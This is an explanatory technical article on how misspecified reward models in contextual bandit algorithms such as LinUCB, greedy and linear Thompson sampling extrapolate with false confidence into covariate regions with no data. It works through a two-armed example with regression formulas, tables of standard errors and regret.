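# Misspecified reward models in contextual bandits: extrapolation to covariate regions with no data and the failure to learn the optimal policy

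## What is a contextual bandit, and what does its reward model decide?

A contextual bandit is a problem of repeated choice in which an algorithm observes some features of a case, picks one of several actions, and then sees the reward of that action only. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler facing a row of them can find out which pays best only by playing them. In the contextual version, the best choice also differs from case to case. Most algorithms fit a statistical model that predicts reward from the features, and they use it both to pick the action that looks best now and to judge which actions are uncertain enough to try. If the model has the wrong form, both uses can fail together. The estimated uncertainty about an action may be low in a region of cases where the algorithm has never tried it, and the algorithm then doesn't gather the observations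 there that would expose the error.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, trace the name to a 2007 paper by Langford and Zhang, and the problem to work from 1979 on "bandit problems with co-variates". Applications now range from news sites to online courses. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, give the example of health apps that send motivational messages to suit the user's current state. Suppose such an app has two messages, one proposing a walk and one proposing a few exercises indoors, and suppose it measures the user's active minutes over the next hour. Each round $t$ then has three steps:

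1. A *context* $x_t$ arrives: the observed features of the case (covariates), here the time of day, the outdoor temperature and the user's activity since morning.
2. The algorithm chooses an *arm* $a_t$, one of the $K$ available actions. Here $K=2$.
3. The algorithm observes the reward $r_t$ of the arm it chose.

When the app sends the walking message, it never learns how the indoor message would have done in that round. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) stresses that unchosen arms give no feedback. In ordinary prediction problems, the learner sees the right label whatever it guessed. *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turns labelled datasets into bandit problems by treating the labels as arms and revealing only whether the chosen label was right. With ten labels,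 a wrong guess then leaves nine possibilities.

The protocol also assumes that a choice does not affect which contexts arrive later. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this assumption to distinguish contextual bandits from reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the situations that follow. The assumption is a simplification for the app, since a walk at noon changes the user's context at one o'clock.

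A *policy* is a rule that maps contexts to arms. Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the true expected reward of arm $a$ at context $x$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ picks the arm with the highest $f^*(x,a)$ at every context, and *regret* is the expected reward lost relative to it, summed over $T$ rounds:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f^*(x_t,\pi^*(x_t))-f^*(x_t,a_t)\big].$$

If the algorithm learns the optimal policy, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and regret grows more slowly than $T$ (sublinear regret). With linear regret, the average loss stays above zero, and the app would keep sending some users the worse message for as long as it ran.

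### From observations to a prediction and a width

With only a handful of possible contexts, an algorithm could run a separate bandit for each one, without a reward model. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT|\mathcal X|\ln T}$ for this approach, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of contexts. But twenty yes-or-no features make over a million contexts, most of which will never come up twice. The algorithm therefore has to apply what it learns in one context to others, which it does through a reward model.

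A *reward model* is a fitted function $f(x,a)$ that predicts the expected reward of an arm given the context. In *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2020) say that a model "induces" the policy that picks the arm with the highest prediction in each context. A common design, which Dimakopoulou and colleagues follow, is to fit a separate regression for each arm on that arm's history. For example, the regression for the walking message uses only the rounds in which the app sent that message.

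In the linear case the prediction is $x^\top\theta_a$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers (usually including a constant 1 for the intercept) and $\theta_a$ holds the arm's $d$ coefficients. Stack the contexts of all earlier rounds with arm $a$ as the rows of a matrix $X_a$, and the rewards of those rounds in a vector $\mathbf r_a$. Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on their size. The solution is

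$$A_a=X_a^\top X_a+I_d,\qquad \hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}X_a^\top \mathbf r_a,$$

where $I_d$ is the identity matrix. The penalty contributes $I_d$, which keeps $A_a$ invertible even when the arm has little data. Many versions multiply it by a tuning constant.

At a new context $x$ the regression yields two numbers for each arm, a prediction and a *confidence width*:

$$\hat\mu_a(x)=x^\top\hat\theta_a,\qquad s_a(x)=\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}.$$

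An arm with no data has $A_a=I_d$, so its prediction is zero and its width is the length of $x$. Each later observation of the arm adds a term $xx^\top$ to $A_a$, which can only narrow the width, and leaves the other arms' regressions unchanged.

Li and colleagues justify the width as follows. If the true expected reward is linear in the context, and the rewards are independent given the contexts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

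$$\big|\hat\mu_a(x)-f^*(x,a)\big|\le \alpha\, s_a(x),\qquad \alpha=1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$ this makes $\alpha$ about 2.36. They add that the formula may be too cautious in practice and that a tuned $\alpha$ may earn more reward. The width also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the coefficients have a Gaussian posterior with mean $\hat\theta_a$ and covariance $A_a^{-1}$, and $s_a(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation of the expected reward at $x$. Both interpretations assume that the linear form is correct, so the width measures only how precisely the data determine the coefficients.

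### Four rules of choice

The simplest way to act on these numbers is to ignore the width. The *greedy* algorithm fits the model by least squares and plays the arm with the highest prediction:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a \hat\mu_a(x_t).$$

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains that the greedy algorithm is appealing because it avoids exploration, which burdens the current user for the benefit of later ones and complicates the engineering. The paper also gives the textbook example of how greedy fails. Two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1, and greedy starts with one sample of each. If the better arm happens to return 0 and the worse one 1, greedy never plays the better arm again, even though its reward model is correctly specified.

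To guard against such accidents, *epsilon-greedy* plays the greedy arm with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and an arm chosen uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Every arm therefore has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/K$ in every context, whatever the model predicts. The drawback is that it keeps trying arms that the data have already shown to be poor.

*LinUCB*, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, directs its exploration with the width. It plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound:

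$$a_t=\arg\max_a\big[\hat\mu_a(x_t)+\alpha\, s_a(x_t)\big].$$

The algorithm can choose an arm because the arm's predicted reward is high or because there is little data on it. On a Yahoo! news dataset of over 33 million events, the method drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a short, general argument for this optimism. Suppose every arm's true expected reward lies within $\alpha s_a(x)$ of its prediction. The optimal arm's upper bound is then at least as high as its true expected reward, and the chosen arm's upper bound is at least as high as that. So the loss in the round is at most the width of the chosen arm's interval, $2\alpha s_{a_t}(x_t)$. A large loss requires a wide interval, and playing the arm narrows it, so the number of large losses is limited. This argument depends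 on the initial assumption. If the best arm's true expected reward lies above its interval, a narrow interval no longer limits the loss, and LinUCB can pass over the best arm without its calculations showing any error.

*Linear Thompson sampling* explores by chance. In each round it draws a set of coefficients for every arm from the posterior and acts as if the draw were true:

$$\tilde\theta_a\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_a,\;v^2A_a^{-1}\big),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a x_t^\top\tilde\theta_a.$$

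The constant $v$ scales the spread. Agrawal and Goyal use a single coefficient vector for all arms and set $v=R\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)}$, where $R$ bounds the size of the noise; the version with one vector per arm comes from Dimakopoulou and colleagues. The drawn reward for arm $a$ has mean $\hat\mu_a(x_t)$ and standard deviation $v\,s_a(x_t)$, so Thompson sampling uses the same two quantities as LinUCB. Agrawal and Goyal prove a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. They emphasise that the Gaussian distributions serve only to design the algorithm and that actual rewards need not follow them. But the proof requires the expected reward to be linear, so the bound does not cover a reward model with the wrong shape.

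These rules differ in the *propensity* they give each arm, meaning the probability with which the algorithm assigns that arm at a given context. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that this is mathematically the same object as the treatment-assignment propensity of causal inference. Under greedy and LinUCB it is zero or one once the context and the past data are fixed, apart from ties. Under Thompson sampling, as *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* (2018) explains, it equals the probability that the arm is optimal. That probability comes from the model's own posterior. With two arms and independent draws, the arm whose prediction is lower by $\Delta$ has propensity

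$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{v\sqrt{s_1(x)^2+s_2(x)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is never exactly zero. But when the gap is four times the denominator, it is about 3 in 100,000, and it falls quickly as the widths narrow. Of the four rules, only epsilon-greedy has a floor on its propensities that does not depend on the model.

### Realizability and its failure

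The guarantees for LinUCB and Thompson sampling assume *realizability*, which means that the true expected reward function $f^*$ belongs to the class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the algorithm fits, such as linear functions. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) notes that under realizability the policy induced by $f^*$ is the best of all policies, so small regret implies large total reward. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) still assumes realizability unless it states otherwise, and *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) calls it standard in the literature and necessary for sublinear regret with general function classes.

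*Misspecification* is the failure of realizability. Guo and Xu consider it common in practice because the process that generates rewards is rarely known, and features may be missing or measured with error. Practitioners also deliberately choose models that are too simple, because these give steadier estimates from little data.

Theorists measure misspecification in two main ways. A worst-case measure takes the largest gap between $f^*$ and its approximation over all contexts and arms. An average measure takes the mean squared gap, which can stay small when the model is very inaccurate only in rare contexts. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) uses a measure that averages over contexts but takes the worst case over a set of rules for assigning arms.

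A misspecified linear model still has a natural target, the *best linear approximation*. For arm $a$ it is the linear function with coefficients

$$\theta_a^{\mathrm{lin}}=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb E_x\big[(f^*(x,a)-x^\top\theta)^2\big],$$

where the expectation runs over a stated distribution of contexts, normally that of all arriving cases. The distribution matters. If $f^*$ is linear, every sufficiently varied set of contexts leads to the same line. If it is curved, each distribution of contexts has its own best line, and an arm's regression sees only the contexts in which the algorithm chose that arm.

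A reward model with the wrong form may do no harm, because the induced policy depends only on which arm has the highest prediction, and a poor approximation can still get that right in every context. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* reports that LinUCB works well in practice even when rewards are not linear. The danger is in contexts where the algorithm has not tried an arm. The contexts where it has tried the arm are that arm's *support*, and prediction outside them is *extrapolation*. Suppose the app starts in winter and sends the indoor message on cold and mild days, when it works less well the warmer it gets. The fitted line slopes down, so it predicts almost no benefit in a heatwave, though users who stay inside because of the heat might follow the message gladly. The regression has no observations from such days, yet after a few thousand cold and mild ones its confidence width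 there can be small.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues warn that methods that rely on their functional form "may be overly optimistic about the extent of the learning so far" and so exploit too early. Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, write that a simple linear model may give estimates with a great deal of certainty for an arm in a region where the algorithm has never observed it. The algorithm may then never try the arm there, so the error may never be corrected, and the algorithm may miss the optimal policy however many rounds it runs.

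## How can a model be certain about an arm where it was never tried?

A fitted reward model can miss the true expected reward at a context $x_0$ because the data are few and noisy, or because the model has the wrong form. More data reduce the error that comes from noise and leave the error that comes from the wrong form. Write $\hat f$ for the fitted reward of one arm and $f^*$ for its true expected reward. Write $\bar f$ for the function that the regression would settle on if the arm went on collecting observations from the same range of contexts forever. Then

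$$\hat f(x_0)-f^*(x_0)=\underbrace{\hat f(x_0)-\bar f(x_0)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\bar f(x_0)-f^*(x_0)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

The confidence width measures estimation error only. It can shrink to almost nothing while the prediction stays wrong by the same amount.

For a linear model, $\bar f$ is the best linear approximation to the true reward function over the contexts in which the algorithm has played the arm. If those contexts cover only half the range, the fit does not limit how far $\bar f$ can be from the true reward function in the other half.

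The same omission occurs elsewhere in machine learning. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that it makes the standard estimates of a model's uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". These estimates usually come from the spread of many fitted functions, such as draws from a posterior or separately trained networks. An error that all the functions share does not affect their spread, and measuring that error would require the true function, which no method has.

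A model that is nearly right on average can still have a large approximation error in particular contexts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a family of two-armed problems in which the mean squared gap between the true reward function and the best linear model, averaged over contexts and arms, is arbitrarily small. One arm's data come only from a strip holding at most 5% of contexts, where its reward is 1, while its reward everywhere else is 0.1. LinUCB's confidence intervals for that arm then narrow around a constant prediction of 1, which is 0.9 too high in at least 95% of contexts. The posterior of linear Thompson sampling concentrates on the same prediction.

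### The standard error of a fitted line

The formula for the width explains how this happens. Take a single feature $x$, a line with an intercept, and $n$ observations $(x_i,r_i)$ of one arm. Treat the contexts as fixed and the noise in the rewards as independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The least-squares line passes through the point of averages $(\bar x,\bar r)$, so its value at $x_0$ is

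$$\hat f(x_0)=\bar r+\hat\beta\,(x_0-\bar x),\qquad \hat\beta=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)\,r_i}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

The average reward $\bar r$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The slope $\hat\beta$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, and its variance works out to $\sigma^2/\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$. If $s_x^2$ is the variance of the arm's contexts, this equals $\sigma^2/(n s_x^2)$. The covariance between $\bar r$ and $\hat\beta$ is zero, because the deviations $x_i-\bar x$ sum to zero. The two variances therefore simply add up, with the slope's multiplied by $(x_0-\bar x)^2$:

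$$\mathrm{SE}(x_0)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{n\,s_x^2}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+k^2},\qquad k=\frac{|x_0-\bar x|}{s_x}.$$

The University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture slides *Estimating the mean response* derive the same result from the variances and covariance of the intercept and slope. Without a ridge penalty, $\mathrm{SE}(x_0)$ is $\sigma$ times the width $s_a(x_0)$ that LinUCB and Thompson sampling use.

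Here $k$ is the distance of $x_0$ from the centre of the data, measured in standard deviations of the arm's contexts. Distance multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, but for any fixed spread of contexts, the standard error still falls towards zero as $1/\sqrt n$ at every $x_0$. At a context ten standard deviations away, 101 times as many observations give the same standard error as at the centre. The formula includes neither the true function nor the number of observations near $x_0$. Leaving them out is correct if the relation really is a straight line, since observations anywhere on a line help to locate all of it.

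Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, limits the formula to cases where $x_0$ is within the range of the data and the relation is linear, with independent, roughly normal errors of equal variance. In its example, a regression of skin cancer mortality on latitude across 49 US states, the standard error grows from 2.75 deaths per 10 million at 40 degrees north, near the average latitude, to 7.42 at 28 degrees. The software also marks 28 degrees as an unusual point. LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, as usually defined, apply the formula to every context without such a warning.

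The error can be large in real data too. Penn State's *Extrapolation* describes an experiment in which researchers counted bacterial colonies at urine concentrations between 0 and 5.80 ml per plate. The fitted line, $16.07+1.616x$, predicted 34.8 colonies at 11.60 ml. When the researchers tested that concentration, they found about 15.1.

### A two-armed example

Let contexts be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let there be two arms with expected rewards

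$$f^*(x,A)=|2x-1|,\qquad f^*(x,B)=0.5,$$

with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. In terms of the health app, $x$ could be the temperature, A the indoor message and B the walking message. Arm A pays 1 on the coldest days, nothing at $x=0.5$, and 1 again on the hottest. The optimal policy plays A when $x$ is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and B in between. The reward model is a separate straight line for each arm, which is right for B and wrong for A.

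Suppose the first 50 observations of A are spread evenly over $[0,0.5]$. On that interval $|2x-1|$ equals $1-2x$, an exact straight line, and apart from noise the regression finds it. Extended to $x=1$, the line predicts $-1$, where the truth is $+1$. The 50 contexts have mean 0.25 and variance $0.5^2/12\approx0.0208$, so the standard error of the prediction is

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac1{50}+\frac{0.75^2}{50\times0.0208}}\approx0.075.$$

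At $x=1$, the model predicts $-1$ for A, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval from about $-1.15$ to $-0.85$. For A to look better than B, this prediction would have to rise above 0.5, an increase of 1.5 or about 20 standard errors. The prediction is wrong by 2, and almost all of this is approximation error.

Someone who knew that A's expected reward is never negative could reject a prediction of $-1$ and raise it to zero. A would still be 0.5 behind B, which is almost seven standard errors.

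More data make the false certainty worse. The fitted line puts A above B only for $x<0.25$, so a greedy algorithm would go on playing A only there. Take 1,000 observations of A in $[0,0.25]$. They lie further from $x=1$ and closer together, with mean 0.125 and variance $0.25^2/12\approx0.0052$. Yet

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac1{1000}+\frac{0.875^2}{1000\times0.0052}}\approx0.038,$$

and A now falls short by about 39 standard errors. The larger sample more than makes up for its worse position. In their 2021 paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues blame the same misjudgement for the erratic behaviour of another regression-based algorithm in simulation: it ignores misspecification, and so it misjudges its uncertainty, particularly where it extrapolates heavily.

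### Why checks on the data pass

An analyst who distrusted the line for A would first check the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted rewards. In the example, they scatter around zero with no pattern and a standard deviation of about 0.1, as expected from noise alone. Adding a squared term to test for curvature does not help either, because its estimated coefficient is zero on average, so most procedures for choosing a model would drop it.

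Keeping the squared term would make the model less certain. With 50 observations, the standard error at $x=1$ rises from 0.075 to 0.42, and A's shortfall drops from 20 standard errors to about 3.6. Much of the certainty at $x=1$ therefore came from leaving the squared term out, a choice the data on $[0,0.5]$ seem to support. But even with the squared term, the prediction is still $-1$ on average, and the standard error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

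The line also passes cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Athey and Imbens describe cross-validation as a guide to prediction for a new unit drawn at random from the same population as the sample. The held-out observations of A also lie in $[0,0.5]$, where the line predicts as well as any function could. The textbook chapter *Prediction and Robustness* explains that data from the observed range can validate a model's assumptions there but give no evidence that the linear relation continues outside it.

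No test that uses only A's rewards on $[0,0.5]$ can detect that the fitted line is wrong beyond $0.5$. Consider a second world in which A's expected reward is $1-2x$ on the whole of $[0,1]$. The line is correct in that world, so A's expected reward at $x=1$ really is $-1$, and each trial of A there has an expected regret of 1.5. On $[0,0.5]$, A's rewards have exactly the same distribution in both worlds. So does any statistic computed from them, including a residual plot, a test of fit or a cross-validation score. Distinguishing the two worlds requires observing A at some $x>0.5$.

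A basic check of the residuals would reveal the misspecification if the data covered the whole range. If the 50 observations of A were spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the best line would be flat at 0.5, and the residuals would form a clear V with a standard deviation of about 0.31, three times that of the noise.

### Why a Bayesian posterior is no more cautious

Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method, accounts for uncertainty about which line is correct but not for the possibility that the reward isn't linear, because its posterior contains only lines. With a flat prior and known noise, A's expected reward at $x=1$ has a normal posterior with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 0.075, the same as in the regression. The posterior probability that A beats B there is about $10^{-89}$, so if the spread of its draws matches the posterior, Thompson sampling would in practice never try A at $x=1$.

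Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, describe the general pattern. When the prior excludes the truth, the posterior concentrates near the member of the model that is closest to the distribution of the data. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. For regression with normal noise of known variance, the divergence reduces to a mean squared gap,

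$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(f^*(x,A)-f(x))^2\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the contexts in the data. In the example these all lie in $[0,0.5]$, and the line $1-2x$ has a divergence of exactly zero. As far as A's own data are concerned, the model isn't misspecified at all.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) concludes that Bayesians must check their models by means outside Bayesian updating, because the harm from a false model can range "from non-existent to profound". Checks against A's existing rewards can't find this fault, though the advice is good in general.

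Bayesian intervals can also fail under misspecification in a better-known way. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that the posterior's covariance can be wrong, so that its intervals cover their own target, the closest member of the model, far less or more often than they should. In the running example the covariance is right, and the 95% interval at $x=1$ contains the extended line's value of $-1$ about 95% of the time, but it almost never contains the true reward.

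### Ridge penalties, missing intercepts and estimated noise

Practical algorithms differ from plain least squares in details that change these numbers. The table gives the average prediction for A at $x=1$ under four versions of the model, each with 50 observations spread evenly over $[0,0.5]$. The last column is the width multiplied by the noise level, 0.1. For the versions without a penalty, this is the standard error.

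| Model for A | Prediction at $x=1$ (truth: 1) | 0.1 × width |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with intercept | −1.00 | 0.075 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.01 | −0.98 | 0.074 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | −0.21 | 0.054 |
| Least squares without intercept | 1.00 | 0.049 |

A ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Athey and Imbens show that it is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ for a prior standard deviation of $\tau$. When the noise is 0.1, a prior standard deviation of 1 gives a penalty of 0.01, which changes almost nothing. The penalty of 1 in the standard LinUCB formula corresponds to a prior standard deviation of only 0.1, and 50 observations are too few to outweigh it. The prediction of $-0.21$ is closer to the truth only because pulling it towards zero happens to move it in the right direction. With 1,000 observations on the same interval,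 the prediction returns to $-0.92$. The penalty also makes the width narrower. Jiménez and colleagues call this kind of distortion estimation bias and note that the usual uncertainty estimates also leave it out.

LinUCB's multiplier matters more than its penalty. Li and colleagues derive a value, $\alpha\approx2.36$, that doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so with noise of 0.1 it amounts to 23.6 standard errors, where a statistician would use about two. After 50 observations, with a penalty of 1, A's upper bound at $x=1$ is still about 1.06, and LinUCB would try A if such a context arrived. Once A has about 110 observations in $[0,0.5]$, the bound falls below 0.5, and LinUCB no longer chooses A over B there. A large multiplier thus delays the false certainty and leaves time for more data to correct the line. Lowering $\alpha$ to earn more reward shortens the delay.

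Li and colleagues added a constant feature to their news data. Without one, the line must pass through zero at $x=0$, and the confidence interval there has zero width before the algorithm has seen any rewards. In the example, this line predicts the correct value of 1 at $x=1$, but only by accident, because the same model predicts 4 there when the observations come from $[0,0.25]$. The line also fits A badly where there are data, predicting 0 at $x=0$ when A's reward is 1, so a residual check would find the fault in this case.

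The noise level is usually unknown too, so a regression estimates it from the residuals. The line for A fits on $[0,0.5]$, so the estimate is near 0.1 and the standard error barely changes. Allowing for the uncertainty in this estimate raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.01.

When a model fits poorly where it has data, the noise estimate includes the misfit. If A's 50 observations were spread over all of $[0,1]$, the estimated noise would be about 0.31 and the standard error at $x=1$ about 0.086, which is larger than the 0.075 obtained with no data beyond $x=0.5$. Jiménez and colleagues show a similar effect in a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. They trained it on a curve with a rapidly varying stretch and almost no noise there. The networks fit that stretch poorly, and the estimated noise rose while their disagreement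 stayed low. In a regression, an inflated noise estimate widens the intervals by the same factor at every context, and the intervals still shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

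## Why does the algorithm not correct its mistake?

A bandit algorithm observes rewards only for the arms it plays, so it tests some of its predictions far more thoroughly than others. If the reward model overestimates an arm's reward in some context, the algorithm plays the arm there, receives lower rewards than predicted and refits the model, so the error tends to be short-lived. But if the model underestimates the arm's reward, the algorithm plays a different arm, whose rewards carry no information about the underestimated one, and the error can last as long as the algorithm runs.

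The greedy algorithm would discover its error if the line overestimated arm A instead of underestimating it. Suppose the expected reward of A in the running example were $1-|2x-1|$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 in the middle and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Fifty observations on $[0,0.5]$ would then give the line $2x$, which predicts 2 at $x=1$ and is therefore too high by 2. The algorithm would play A the first time a context near 1 arrived, and the reward would fall about 20 noise standard deviations short of the prediction. Six such observations would pull the prediction below 0.5, the reward of B. Each would add 0.5 to the regret, for a total of 3. A straight line still couldn't follow the true curve, and later refits might swing back and forth, but the algorithm would at least have data from the right half of the range. In the original example, the line predicts $-1$ at $x=1$ where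 the truth is $+1$, so the greedy algorithm never tries A there.

### A loss that never fades

The greedy algorithm plays A only when $x$ is below about $0.25$, so A gets a quarter of all rounds and B gets the rest. Each arm's fitted line is accurate where the algorithm plays that arm, so every new observation agrees with the model apart from noise.

The algorithm loses reward only when $x$ is above 0.75, where A would pay $2x-1$ and it plays B for 0.5. Its average loss per round is

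$$\int_{0.75}^{1}\big[(2x-1)-0.5\big]\,dx=0.0625.$$

The optimal policy earns 0.625 per round on average, so the algorithm permanently loses a tenth of the attainable reward. Regret grows linearly, while the model's estimated uncertainty shrinks. The table shows A's predicted shortfall of 1.5 relative to B at $x=1$ over time, starting from the 50 observations on $[0,0.5]$.

| Further rounds | Observations of A | Standard error at $x=1$ | Shortfall in standard errors | Regret |
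|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.075 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.050 | 30 | 62.5 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 0.023 | 66 | 625 |
| 100,000 | 25,050 | 0.0076 | 196 | 6,250 |

None of the 25,050 observations comes from a context above 0.5.

### What optimism and random draws can do

LinUCB adds $\alpha$ times the confidence width to each prediction, so it would play A at $x=1$ only if

$$\alpha\,\big[s_A(1)-s_B(1)\big]>1.5.$$

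Optimism thus helps only while the width is large enough to make up for most of the model's error.

Optimism gives stronger protection in a bandit without contexts, where the width for an arm depends only on how often the algorithm has played that arm. Many versions also let $\alpha$ grow slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln t}$, so the upper bound of a neglected arm keeps rising until the algorithm tries it again. A fitted line removes this safeguard because playing A on cold days also shrinks the width for A on hot days, in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\ln t}$ doesn't help, because $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$ still goes to zero. An optimistic algorithm therefore has only a limited period in which to discover the error, however large its $\alpha$.

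Thompson sampling never gives an arm a probability of exactly zero, which might seem to guarantee that it tries A at $x=1$ sooner or later. Suppose that for $t$ rounds it has played A only on $[0,0.25]$, in a quarter of the rounds, and B elsewhere. The squared widths at $x=1$ are then about $592/t$ for A and $5.3/t$ for B. If the spread of the draws matches the posterior, $v=0.1$, and the propensity of A at $x=1$ is

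$$p_t=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.5}{0.1\sqrt{597/t}}\right)\approx\Phi\big(-0.61\sqrt t\,\big)\le\tfrac12\,e^{-0.19\,t}.$$

The bound uses the inequality $\Phi(-z)\le\frac12e^{-z^2/2}$ for positive $z$. After 100 rounds the bound is about 3 in a billion. Because the bounds form a geometric series, their sum from round 100 onwards is finite, about 2 in 100 million, even if every arriving context were $x=1$. The bound falls more slowly closer to the middle, with an exponent of about $0.11\,t$ at $x=0.5$, but the sum is still finite. An always-positive propensity guarantees repeated trials only if it falls slowly enough for its sum to diverge. So with positive probability, and here with near certainty, Thompson sampling never again plays A in the right half of the range.

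Thompson sampling explores more at the start if its draws are spread more widely than the posterior. With two coefficients per line, a horizon of 100,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the scaling in Agrawal and Goyal's proof makes the draws about 16 times as dispersed as the posterior. A's shortfall after the first 50 observations is then little more than one standard deviation, so Thompson sampling would try A at $x=1$ in roughly one in ten such contexts. The extra spread was meant for noise, but it also happens to cover some of the misspecification, as a large $\alpha$ does in LinUCB.

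### One observation in the right place

Early trials matter so much because an observation far from the others has high *leverage*, meaning it strongly affects the fitted line at its own context. Let $h=s_A(1)^2$ be the squared width at $x=1$ before the new observation. Least squares then moves the prediction at $x=1$ by a fraction $h/(1+h)$ of the gap between the observed and predicted reward.

Suppose the app has sent the indoor message only five times, at $x=0.05$, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and then sends it once on the hottest possible day, $x=1$. Ignoring noise, $h$ is 5.8, so the prediction at $x=1$ moves 85% of the way from $-1$ to $+1$, to about 0.71. The new line runs from 0.51 at $x=0$ to 0.71 at $x=1$. This is above B at every context, so a greedy algorithm would now always play A. Its average reward would at first be 0.5, lower than the 0.5625 from keeping its previous policy,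 but it would collect the observations that reveal A's V shape.

The same observation has less effect if it comes later. After 50 observations on $[0,0.5]$, $h$ is 0.56, and one trial at $x=1$ raises the prediction only to $-0.28$. It takes six such trials to raise A above B, and 21 after 1,000 observations on $[0,0.25]$. Two copies of the same app could therefore end up with different policies because one happened to send a message on a hot afternoon in its first week.

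### Missing data and missing policies

The algorithm in the running example has two separate problems: its data never reveal the better policy, and its model class cannot express it. The line for A minus the line for B is itself a line, so it changes sign at most once. Two straight lines can induce only policies that play one arm up to some cut-off and the other arm beyond it. The optimal policy needs two cut-offs, at 0.25 and 0.75. If the algorithm plays A below a cut-off $c$ and B above it, its average reward is

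$$V(c)=\int_0^c|2x-1|\,dx+0.5\,(1-c),$$

which is highest at $c=0.25$, where it equals 0.5625. Playing A only above 0.75 gives the same value by symmetry, and no other cut-off policy does better. The greedy algorithm has thus already found a best policy that two lines can induce. Measured against that benchmark its regret is zero, although it loses 0.0625 per round against the optimal policy.

A richer model removes only the limit on what the model can express. If the model for A includes a squared term, it can represent the curve $0.25+(2x-1)^2$, which crosses 0.5 at exactly 0.25 and 0.75 and so gives the optimal policy. But with observations only on $[0,0.5]$, adding the term leaves the average prediction at $x=1$ unchanged. Conversely, if the app sent both messages at random on days of every temperature, the data would clearly show the V shape, but two lines could still do no better than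 0.5625.

The lack of data can also prevent the algorithm from learning a better policy that its model class can express. Suppose A's reward on the right half rose twice as steeply, to 2 at $x=1$. Two lines could then represent the policy that plays A when $x > 0.625$, which earns about 0.78 per round. A greedy algorithm that starts from the same 50 observations would still settle on playing A when $x < 0.25$ and earn 0.5625 per round. Its regret would grow linearly even against the best policy that its model can express.

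### Incomplete learning when the model is right

Economists and control theorists studied this problem long before the term "contextual bandit" existed, mostly under the assumption that the model was correct. In what they call *incomplete learning*, the decision-maker has a positive probability of settling on a suboptimal policy that no longer produces the data needed to correct it. The usual cause is *certainty equivalence*, which means estimating the unknown quantities and then acting as if the estimates were exact, as the greedy algorithm does in bandits.

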